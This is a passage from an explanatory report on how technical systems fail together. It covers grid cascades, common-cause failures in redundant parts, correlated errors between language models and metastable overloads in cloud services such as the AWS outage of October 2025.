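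The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that its reactors could not make up for generators that failed to regulate voltage as required. It also said that several factors had combined to exceed what the N-1 rule covers. This describes the rule fairly, since no single loss explains the collapse, but it is weaker as a defence because UKERC considered the conditions difficult, though neither unexpected nor unmanageable. However, UKERC also notes that Red Eléctrica had identified the gap in the rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. The panel did not assign liability, and it traced the collapse to conventional equipment, settings and rules. None of the causes it identified involved AI.

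Less than three weeks later, on 18 May, North Macedonia had a blackout with a similar cause. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the operator had run the grid above its 420-kilovolt limit until every transformer between the 400-kilovolt and 110-kilovolt networks disconnected.

### Europe, 8 January 2021

A cascade can also split a grid without causing a blackout. On the afternoon of 8 January 2021, warm weather and the Orthodox Christmas holiday kept demand low in the Balkans, while western and central Europe were cold. Large amounts of power flowed north-west through Ernestinovo, a substation in Croatia. Its lines connect to two heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins them.

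ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) describes how the flow through the coupler set off several alarms between noon and 2 p.m. Staff judged the situation stable because forecasts showed no further increase. The flow then rose above the forecast, and a relay opened the coupler at 2:04:25 p.m. while staff were still discussing what to do.

The N-1 calculations had produced no warning because the Croatian operator's model treated the two busbars as a single point. The coupler did not appear in the model, so the automatic security analysis could not test its loss. Another line between Ernestinovo and Hungary had been out of service since 5 January because of a faulty circuit breaker. ENTSO-E estimated that the coupler would have carried about 400 megawatts less if that line had been working.

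The power moved to transformers in the substation. They overloaded and disconnected, and the power then moved to neighbouring lines. According to Modern Power Systems, a Serbian line, Subotica–Novi Sad, disconnected at 2:04:48.9. Within another 20 seconds, distance relays had disconnected every line along a boundary from the Romanian–Ukrainian border to the Adriatic, splitting Europe's grid in two. The north-west was 5,800 megawatts short, and the south-east had a surplus of the same size.

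Both parts kept operating. The shortage in the north-western area was large, but the area had hundreds of gigawatts of demand, so the frequency fell only from 50 to 49.74 hertz. Generators there automatically increased their output. France and Italy disconnected about 1,700 megawatts of industrial demand under contracts that allowed this, and direct-current links from the Nordic countries and Great Britain supplied up to 595 megawatts. In the south-east, generators reduced their output, and an automatic scheme in Turkey disconnected 975 megawatts of generation. Operators rejoined the two areas at 3:08 p.m., just over an hour after the split.

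The split helped to end the cascade because it disconnected the overloaded lines along the boundary and each area had enough reserves to balance its own supply and demand. But about 5,200 megawatts of generation had disconnected, some of it in breach of the rules, and a grid with less spare capacity might have struggled badly without it. CEENERGYNEWS attributes part of the success in containing the cascade to lessons from November 2006, when an earlier split cut off power to about 15 million European households.

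Automatic load shedding had also saved Spain and Portugal once before. On 24 July 2021, a wildfire in southern France knocked out the lines bringing power to the peninsula. According to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, the separation lasted about an hour and disconnected some customers but did no major damage to the power system. Load shedding could correct the problem that day because the peninsula was short of power.

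## Redundancy and why backups fail together

Grid operators who follow the N-1 rule and people who buy spare parts rely on failures rarely coinciding. A common-cause failure can defeat both precautions.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a pump fails in one trial out of 100. Two pumps that fail independently both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of trials, or once in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood in the pump room. These shared failures occur in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of trials. The remaining failures are independent and coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of trials. In total, both pumps fail in about 0.0011 of trials, about eleven times as often as independent pumps.

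Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model. Let q be the probability that one part fails, β the share of its failures that have a common cause, and n the number of parts. The probability that all of them fail is approximately

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

Adding parts shrinks ((1 − β)q)ⁿ but leaves βq unchanged. The table shows how often all the parts fail together if q = 0.01.

| Identical parts | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
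|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,904 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 9,999 | 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of pump failures disable every pump at once, adding a third pump to a pair lowers the risk of losing them all by only 7%. Keeping two pumps and halving these shared failures lowers it by 45%, so moving one pump to a higher floor may reduce the risk more than buying another.

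The nuclear industry developed these methods. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guideline to a 1975 US reactor safety study. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta-factor model has become the usual choice because IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, includes it. *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from the software company PTC, explains that the model assumes a common cause disables every part in the group. This assumption is too pessimistic if, for example, a flood reaches only two of four pumps.

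β is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare, so engineers look at what the parts have in common, such as their design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. AI services are too new and change too often to have a failure record long enough for estimating β.

### Programs written separately

Copying a program does not protect against its bugs, because every copy contains them. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the output that a majority of the versions produce. The full benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes.

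*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

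Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed in all of those tests. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

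Several students made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Under either explanation, using separate teams would help least on the most misleading parts of a task.

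The experiment used short programs for a single problem, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that calculations based on independence overstate the method's benefit, not that the method never works.

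Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption that redundant programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, for example, independence implies that both fail together once in 10 billion runs, and checking this would take tens of billions of tests.

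Separately written programs are still useful if there is a safe response when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnect when the results of two different programs are too far apart. The crew can then land safely using backup procedures. Swedish railway engineers near Gothenburg also used two programs and had the signals turn red if the results differed. Comparing results catches an error that only one program makes, but not an error that both make in the same way.

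### How extra safeguards can backfire

Scott Sagan had searched the nuclear archives for near misses. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, he argued that there are three ways that extra safeguards can make an organisation less safe.

- Extra parts add complexity and new ways to fail. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, metal plates that designers had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Extra guards create a similar problem because any of them might help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of five has a 0.5% chance of including such a person, and a force of 50 has a 4.9% chance.
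- People feel less responsible when others are also responsible. A pharmacist who knows that software checks every prescription may look less carefully, while the software's designers may assume that the pharmacist will catch its mistakes.
- Managers who feel protected may take more risks. A company with two network lines might postpone repairs to one of them or run more of its business over both.

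Knight and Leveson describe a simpler version of the complexity problem in a footnote, noting that extra components can make the whole system less reliable. They add that backup parts help little if they are not reliable enough themselves. If three parts each independently give the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

Sagan explained how redundancy can cause harm and gave examples, but he did not estimate how often it does more harm than good. His argument is a reason to examine how people and equipment will react to a backup before installing it, but it does not show that a hospital would be better off without a generator.

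### One update on millions of computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. The update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one caused a memory error, according to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026). Many machines crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand.

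A spare server gave no protection if it ran the same software and had received the same update, even on another continent. Here β was close to 1 for the affected machines, although their hardware was sound. A computer with a different operating system or security product would have kept working, but few organisations want to pay to maintain two different systems. The fault was in conventional software and did not involve AI.

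### Drone strikes in the Gulf

Cloud companies spread their equipment over several sites to protect customers against local accidents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, each with one or more data centres. The zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

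The short distance between zones allows customers to keep identical copies of their data in several of them. A database that waits for another copy to confirm each change gets slower as the distance between them grows. A signal's round trip through fibre-optic cable takes about 1 millisecond between sites 100 kilometres apart, and about 40 milliseconds between sites 4,000 kilometres apart. Keeping copies 100 kilometres apart is enough to protect them from the same fire, but not from the same war.

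In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain. An AWS notice in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* lists two of the three UAE zones as significantly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services were affected because they depended on the damaged zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that many recovery plans assumed at most one zone would fail at a time.

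Bahrain had lost only one zone in March. AWS began advising customers to move elsewhere, and most did so before the loss of another zone in April took the whole region offline, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Like grid operators after a first line fails, they had limited time to prepare for the next loss. Customers who stayed learned in September that AWS had given up on restoring data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

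Copies in another region protected customers. On its status page *AWS Outage* (2026), the software company Red Hat advised those using its service in the UAE in March to restore their systems from remote backups, ideally in Europe. AP noted that the disruption was local, unlike earlier AWS software failures that affected users worldwide. Keeping backups far away therefore protects against bombs and floods but does little against a faulty update that reaches every site.

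### The London power failure

The failure at a Google data centre in London on 20 October 2026 happened without an attack or a widespread disaster. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), the site had two independent power feeds, batteries for about five minutes, and generators with two controllers to start them. Staff could also connect it by hand to a standby utility supply.

Staff had opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs after a generator test on 14 October revealed problems. Feed A was carrying the entire load when an underground cable outside the site failed at 6:53 a.m. The controllers should then have started the generators, but their voltage sensors were on the utility's side of the open breaker. The sensors still detected voltage on feed B, although no electricity from it could reach the building, so the controllers did not start the generators.

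The backup controller did not help because it ran the same logic and used the same sensors. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller again blocked the transfer because of the voltage on feed B. The batteries ran out at about 7:00. Staff then switched to the standby supply, which restored power to the facility at 7:54. Most customers' systems were not working again until 1:08 p.m., partly because storage devices that had lost power abruptly needed hours to recover.

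The site would probably have survived if feed B had been either working normally or completely dead, because the sensors would have shown its state correctly. The design flaw mattered only during this kind of maintenance, which was possible because redundancy let the site run on one feed. Google has since changed the logic to check the breaker's position as well as the voltage, and is examining other sites with similar controllers. Staff at the London site now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift.

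The failure spread beyond the affected zone, which Google attributes mainly to surges of demand on neighbouring zones and hidden dependencies between zones. Royal Mail, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among the businesses affected (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

Backup equipment has failed at other Google sites too. In March 2025, a loss of mains power in Ohio triggered a cascading failure in the backup battery system, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted*. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a 3-millisecond voltage drop in the Netherlands in July 2026 led to a cooling failure and interrupted several services for almost 15 hours.

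### One supplier behind many services

A cloud provider can also make companies that otherwise have little to do with each other fail at the same time. In June 2025, an insufficiently tested feature at Google Cloud disrupted services including Spotify and Discord, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. A customer who used one of these services as a fallback for another might not have known that both relied on Google. Such shared dependence is one reason regulators have begun to supervise critical suppliers.

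Concentration can also reduce failures. A large provider can afford several sites and specialist staff, so a small hospital's own server would probably fail more often than a rented one. But failures of separate servers would be spread over the year, whereas a cloud failure can affect hundreds of hospitals at once, making it harder for neighbouring hospitals to take each other's patients. Average downtime does not show whether failures coincide.

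### Algorithmic monoculture

Organisations that use the same AI model share its mistakes even if the service never goes down. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm or on algorithms built from the same components.

*Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who choose from the same applicants, one after the other. An algorithm ranks the applicants more accurately than either employer's own staff, so each employer prefers to use it. Yet even without a breakdown or sudden shock, the two can end up with worse hires on average than if both had relied on their staff. When the algorithm underrates a good applicant, it does so for both employers, whereas independent staff might give that person another chance.

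Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that systems trained on the same data more often fail the same people. The results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to different tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

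Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that their AI model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, the share was around 20%. Some applicants are a poor fit for every employer, so not all of this gap comes from shared mistakes.

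The 33% baseline also exaggerates how much the models resemble each other, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question and counting only agreement beyond that level. Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect, since good models would agree on the right answer and the researchers would count that agreement as a shared error. For a hospital with two AI tools, however, a plausible wrong answer is as dangerous as any other cause of shared errors.

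### Voting and switching between models

Newer studies measure how much a group of models gains from its diversity, and their results generally resemble those of Knight and Leveson. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

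A vote can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not show which one. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

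*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No method that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by switching between models, could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on these problems. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 8%.

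Correlations between pairs of models do not reveal this limit. Suppose that three models are each wrong on half of all questions and that each pair is wrong together on a quarter. The questions could be of four equally common types, as in either of these cases:

| Question type | Case 1: models that are wrong | Case 2: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
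| 4 | None | A, B and C |

The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but the three models never all fail together in case 1 and do so on a quarter of questions in case 2. Chen found that pairwise correlations predicted complete failure on only about 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate.

How independent models' errors are depends on which models are combined and, to a large degree, on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three well-known models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The figure for Claude and Gemini was 0.74, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between them on 62 other tasks. A company that wants two models to check each other therefore has to measure their shared errors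 on its own work.

Asking the same model again adds very little, because the second answer tends to repeat the first one's errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates in four datasets. The errors of two answers from the same model had correlations between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models.

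These measurements of AI models come from examinations, forecasts and programming exercises. It is an inference that AI tools in hospitals or control rooms would fail together to a similar degree.

### When AI services go down

AI services also stop working altogether. Haranas's list of the year's biggest cloud failures includes several outages of Anthropic's Claude in August 2026 and one of Google's Gemini. The London power failure also affected Vertex AI Workbench, a Google service for developing AI models, according to Google Cloud's incident report.

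During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported problems with the connectors that give their AI assistants access to Microsoft services. A company that switched from one assistant to the other would still have been unable to search its email. Microsoft traced the outage to a network capacity upgrade and ruled out AI as a cause, according to Khaleej Times.

The models themselves may also have failed together. *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026), a newsletter from The Business Index, claims that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down on the same day for the same reason. Without confirmation from the providers, this is weak evidence of a shared cause, because users leaving one failed service can overload its rivals.

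The value of a second AI provider depends on what has gone wrong.

| Problem | Does a second provider help? |
|---|---|
| One provider's software or computers fail | Yes, if the other has spare capacity |
| A cloud site that both providers rent fails | No, unless one of them can move elsewhere |
| Email, login or patient records are unavailable | No, because the other model needs them too |
| The customer loses power or its network connection | No |
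| Staff notice a wrong answer | Sometimes, but the other model may make the same mistake |
| Nobody notices a wrong answer | No, because nobody has a reason to switch |

A second provider can still be well worth having. Suppose that each of two services is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the downtime had a shared cause, both would be down together for about 4.6 hours. That is about 21 times as long, but far less than the 44 hours of downtime with a single provider.

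Catching wrong answers requires a different arrangement, in which both models do the same task and a person examines any disagreement. The hospital that uses AI to sort scans could send disputed cases to a radiologist, much as the A310's flap controls disconnect when their programs produce different results. If the two models resembled the average pair in the smaller data set of Kim and colleagues, they would give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, and the radiologist would never see those cases.

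The hospital also has to prepare in advance to switch AI providers. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and the new provider needs permission to handle patient data. Testing the switch on a quiet day would reveal such problems.

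## How automatic recovery works and how it can prolong a failure

A hospital may need hours to switch AI providers by hand. Computers and networks automatically correct most of their faults within seconds, and users rarely notice. But in several well-documented failures, automatic recovery spread the original fault or kept a service down after the fault was gone.

### The five steps of self-correction

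A self-correcting system measures something, compares the result with a target, selects a response, acts, and checks whether the action worked. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the effect of each action shows up in the next measurement. Protective relays in a power grid run a simple version of this loop. The table's example is a cloud service that replaces failed servers and redirects their traffic.

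| Step | What the software does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Sends each server a test message | A healthy server answers late because the network is slow, and the software counts it as dead |
| Compare | Compares the number of working servers with the number needed | The target is a month old, and traffic has grown since |
| Decide | Chooses how many servers to start or remove | The response is too strong and turns a shortage into a surplus |
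| Act | Redirects traffic to the remaining servers | They receive more than they can handle |
| Check | Confirms that the service works again | The check comes before the new servers have taken on any load |

A response that works well with fresh measurements can be too strong if the measurements are old. Suppose a service needs 100 servers and has just lost ten. Once a minute, its recovery software adds enough servers to make up a fixed share of the shortage it measures, or removes the same share of any surplus.

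| Share corrected each minute | With current measurements | With measurements one minute old |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The shortage halves every minute | A small surplus follows, then the number settles |
| 100% | The shortage is gone after one minute | The number swings for ever between ten too few and ten too many |
| 150% | The number overshoots, then settles | The swings grow, and after six minutes 36 servers are missing |

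Two programs that each correct shortages well alone, even with old measurements, can overcorrect when they run at once without coordination. If each makes up 75% of any shortage, together they correct 150% of it, and the swings between shortage and surplus grow.

### How the Internet recovered from congestion collapse

In October 1986 the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson, who worked at the laboratory, explained the cause and how to fix it in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988).

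Computers send data over the Internet in small packets, and the receiver confirms each one. If no confirmation arrives before a timer runs out, the sender transmits the packet again, which repairs occasional losses. But on a busy network, packets wait in queues, and the timer can run out for a packet that is only late. The sender then transmits a copy, which lengthens the queues and makes more timers run out. Jacobson calculated that the rule then commonly used to set the timer could cope with a network load of at most about 30%. Above that, computers responded to rising load by resending packets that were still on their way.

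Jacobson's fix treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and makes the sender slow down. A round trip is the time it takes for a packet to reach the receiver and for the confirmation to come back. Suppose a computer has been sending 32 packets per round trip. After a loss, it starts again with one packet. It doubles the number every round trip until it reaches 16, half the old rate, and then increases it by one per round trip. Getting back to 32 takes about 20 round trips. Jacobson also changed the timer that triggers resending so that it allows for variation in travel times, and the sender waits longer after each repeated failure before trying again.

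These rules need no central controller because each computer acts on its own measurements. When packets disappear, all the computers slow down and the queues shrink. Later versions of these rules still control most Internet traffic, which makes congestion control one of the most successful examples of self-correction.

Jacobson's method still has weaknesses. It infers congestion from packet loss, which he could rely on because packets were rarely damaged in transit on most connections of the time. On a poor radio link, interference destroys packets and the sender slows down even if the network is not congested. The method also depends on senders following the rules. It protects the network between two computers but not the programs running on them, so a server can receive every packet promptly and still be too busy to answer.

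### The telephone switches of January 1990

AT&T's long-distance telephone network failed on 15 January 1990 because its switches recovered in a way that disabled their neighbours. Bruce Sterling describes the failure in *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992). A switch in New York detected a minor internal fault and went out of service for a few seconds to reset itself, as its designers intended. It sent messages to other switches so that they would route calls elsewhere. After the reset it resumed passing on calls, and its neighbours registered it as back in service when they received the first of these calls.

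A month earlier, AT&T had installed new software with a mistake in it. If a neighbouring switch received a second call from the recovered switch within about a hundredth of a second of the first, while it was still updating its records, the second call damaged its data. The neighbour detected the damage and reset itself. Its backup processor ran the same program, so it was just as vulnerable. When the neighbour came back, it too passed on calls, and the switches around it began to fail in the same way.

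The failure lasted nine hours, and about 70 million calls did not go through. Engineers stabilised the network by reducing the number of messages between switches, so that two rarely arrived so close together, and then reinstalled the older software. In terms of the branching process used for power grids, each reset had been causing more than one further reset on average, and the lighter traffic reduced that average to below one.

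Each switch had responded correctly to its own fault. If the New York switch had stayed down, AT&T would have lost one switch and routed calls around it.

### Metastable failures

The telephone network recovered once engineers removed the conditions that kept the resets going. Some overloads sustain themselves even after the original fault has gone and every component works again. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) named these overloads metastable failures and described examples based on outages at Facebook. In the paper's terms, a trigger starts the failure and a sustaining effect keeps it going. The paper found that the root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability.

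Automatic retries are a recovery feature that can prolong a failure. Like spare parts, they help a great deal if failures are independent, but requests to an overloaded service tend to fail together.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. If a client (a program that sends requests) gets no answer within one second, it tries again, up to two more times. The service works through its queue in order, including requests from clients that have stopped waiting. A fault halves its capacity to 500 requests a second, and the queue grows by 200 a second.

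If the fault ends after three seconds, 600 requests are waiting. The service answers them all in time and clears the queue within another two seconds. If the fault lasts five seconds, the service does not recover:

1. After 2.5 seconds, 500 requests are waiting. New requests now have to wait longer than a second, so they fail.
2. A second later, clients begin to repeat the failed requests, and attempts rise from 700 to 1,400 a second. After another second they reach 2,100.
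3. When the fault ends, about 2,400 requests are waiting. The service handles 1,000 a second again, but 2,100 arrive, so the queue keeps growing.

The service is now working at full capacity, but its answers arrive too late to use. If nobody intervenes, the queue can shrink only when attempts fall below 1,000 a second. Since every new request causes three attempts, new demand has to drop below about 333 a second, less than half the level the service handled easily before the fault. In general, a service with capacity C whose clients retry r times recovers on its own only when new demand falls below C/(1 + r).

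| Retries per request | Attempts per second when everything fails | New demand at which the service recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | Below 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,400 | Below 500 |
| 2 | 2,100 | Below 333 |
| 4 | 3,500 | Below 200 |

Real systems can multiply attempts further. If three layers of software between a user and a database each try a request three times, one click can produce 27 attempts.

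*Metastable Failures*, an explainer by The Coder Cafe, distinguishes three states that also apply to this example. Below 333 requests a second, the service is stable, meaning it recovers from any temporary fault. Between 333 and 1,000, it is vulnerable, meaning it works normally but a large enough fault can push it into the third, metastable state. To stay out of the vulnerable range at 700 requests a second, the operator would need capacity for 2,100. Most of that capacity would sit idle on ordinary days, so companies have a strong financial reason to run services in the vulnerable range.

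Like retries, an empty cache can prolong an overload. A cache stores answers to frequent requests to reduce the load on the main database. Suppose a cache answers 90% of 5,000 requests a second, leaving 500 for a database that can handle 1,000. If the cache loses its contents, all 5,000 requests go to the database. The database then answers too slowly to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

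Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, so the problem was not peculiar to Facebook. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable failures. Retries were the most common sustaining effect. Companies choose which incidents to describe in public, and most often describe large ones, so these figures are a poor guide to how common metastable failures are among all faults.

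Marc Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed Bronson and colleagues' work but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because similar problems had long been known in control engineering, health care and operations research. The congestion collapse of 1986 supports his view, since unnecessary retransmissions sustained that overload too.

Predicting these failures remains difficult. In 2021 Bronson and colleagues considered building systems that withstand previously unseen metastable failures an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing mathematics, simulation and small working imitations of a service to predict when the service becomes vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model that predicts whether a system has a metastable state at all. Both are short workshop papers, and the first demonstrates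 its method on a simple example, which is much easier to model than a cloud provider with hundreds of services.

The mechanism does not depend on what the servers compute, so AI services should be vulnerable to it too, perhaps more than most services. A long answer from a language model can occupy expensive hardware for a minute, so a late answer wastes more capacity than a late database lookup. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, may also respond to a failed step by trying several alternatives, which a simple limit on retries would not catch. These are inferences from how the technology works, not findings from AI outages.

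### AWS, October 2025

An outage at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a conflict between two automated processes and continued for about 12 hours after engineers repaired the damage. AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025), gives all times in Pacific time.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Because machines are constantly added and removed, AWS automated updates to this directory. One program regularly produced a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of a second program, each in a separate availability zone, applied the plans, so that the directory would stay up to date if one copy failed.

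Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. On the night of 19 October, one copy passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. By the time it reached the main DynamoDB address, another copy had applied a newer plan there and begun deleting old ones. The slow copy's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the newer plan with its older one. The other copy's clean-up then deleted the older plan as obsolete, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

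The automation could not repair this because deleting the active plan had left the directory in an inconsistent state that prevented all three copies from applying a new plan. From 11:48 p.m., programs that looked up DynamoDB found no address. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and manually restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

The longer part of the outage then began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software registers each physical machine for a limited time and needs DynamoDB to renew the registration. While DynamoDB was down, registrations gradually expired across the region, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on unregistered machines. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to register all the unregistered machines at once. There were so many that attempts expired before finishing, and the software put them back in the queue.

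Suppose the software can register 1,000 machines a minute and an attempt expires after ten minutes. A queue of 8,000 machines would clear in eight minutes, but a queue of 20,000 would take 20 minutes, so many attempts would expire while waiting and the software would have to start them again.

AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for it, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected parts of the management software at 4:14 a.m. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every machine was registered again.

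EC2's recovery then disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines. New virtual servers need network settings, but hours of delayed updates had piled up, so some servers started without a working connection. The load balancers use automatic health checks to remove machines that do not respond. The checks on these servers failed, passed when the settings arrived, and failed again, so the load balancers kept removing the servers and putting them back. This overloaded the health-check system. Its checks fell behind, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of service in entire zones, even though much of it was healthy. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors.

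Other safeguards failed in smaller ways. The customer support website moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate users. It was designed to cope if the account system gave no response, but that system returned wrong responses instead. Redshift, a data-analysis service, responded to expired credentials by replacing the affected machines. No replacements were available, so databases that might have waited for new credentials became unavailable, some until the following day.

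Any long interruption of DynamoDB, whatever its cause, would have let the registrations expire, so the collapse in EC2 exposed a more general weakness than the conflict over the DNS record did. The initial timing was unusual, though AWS has an interest in presenting its failure as an unlikely coincidence. AWS's account describes conventional automation throughout and mentions no AI.

Microsoft's Azure cloud had a related failure the following week. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that a faulty configuration disabled machines in its content delivery network, which brings web content closer to users. These machines dropped out of the pool, and the resulting imbalance degraded service in regions the fault had not reached. Engineers restored capacity slowly to avoid overloading the returning machines.

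### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Rerouting did far more damage on 12 November 2026, when Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed worldwide. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), Microsoft's final report, published on 20 November, dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Not every customer was cut off for that long. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, the email specialist Tony Redmond (2026) puts his own outage at nearly 18 hours.

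Users reach Exchange Online through gateway servers. In July Microsoft had installed a software fix with a hidden defect on these servers. Under certain loads, the defect caused too many tasks to queue for the same shared resource, and work stalled. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker ones. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

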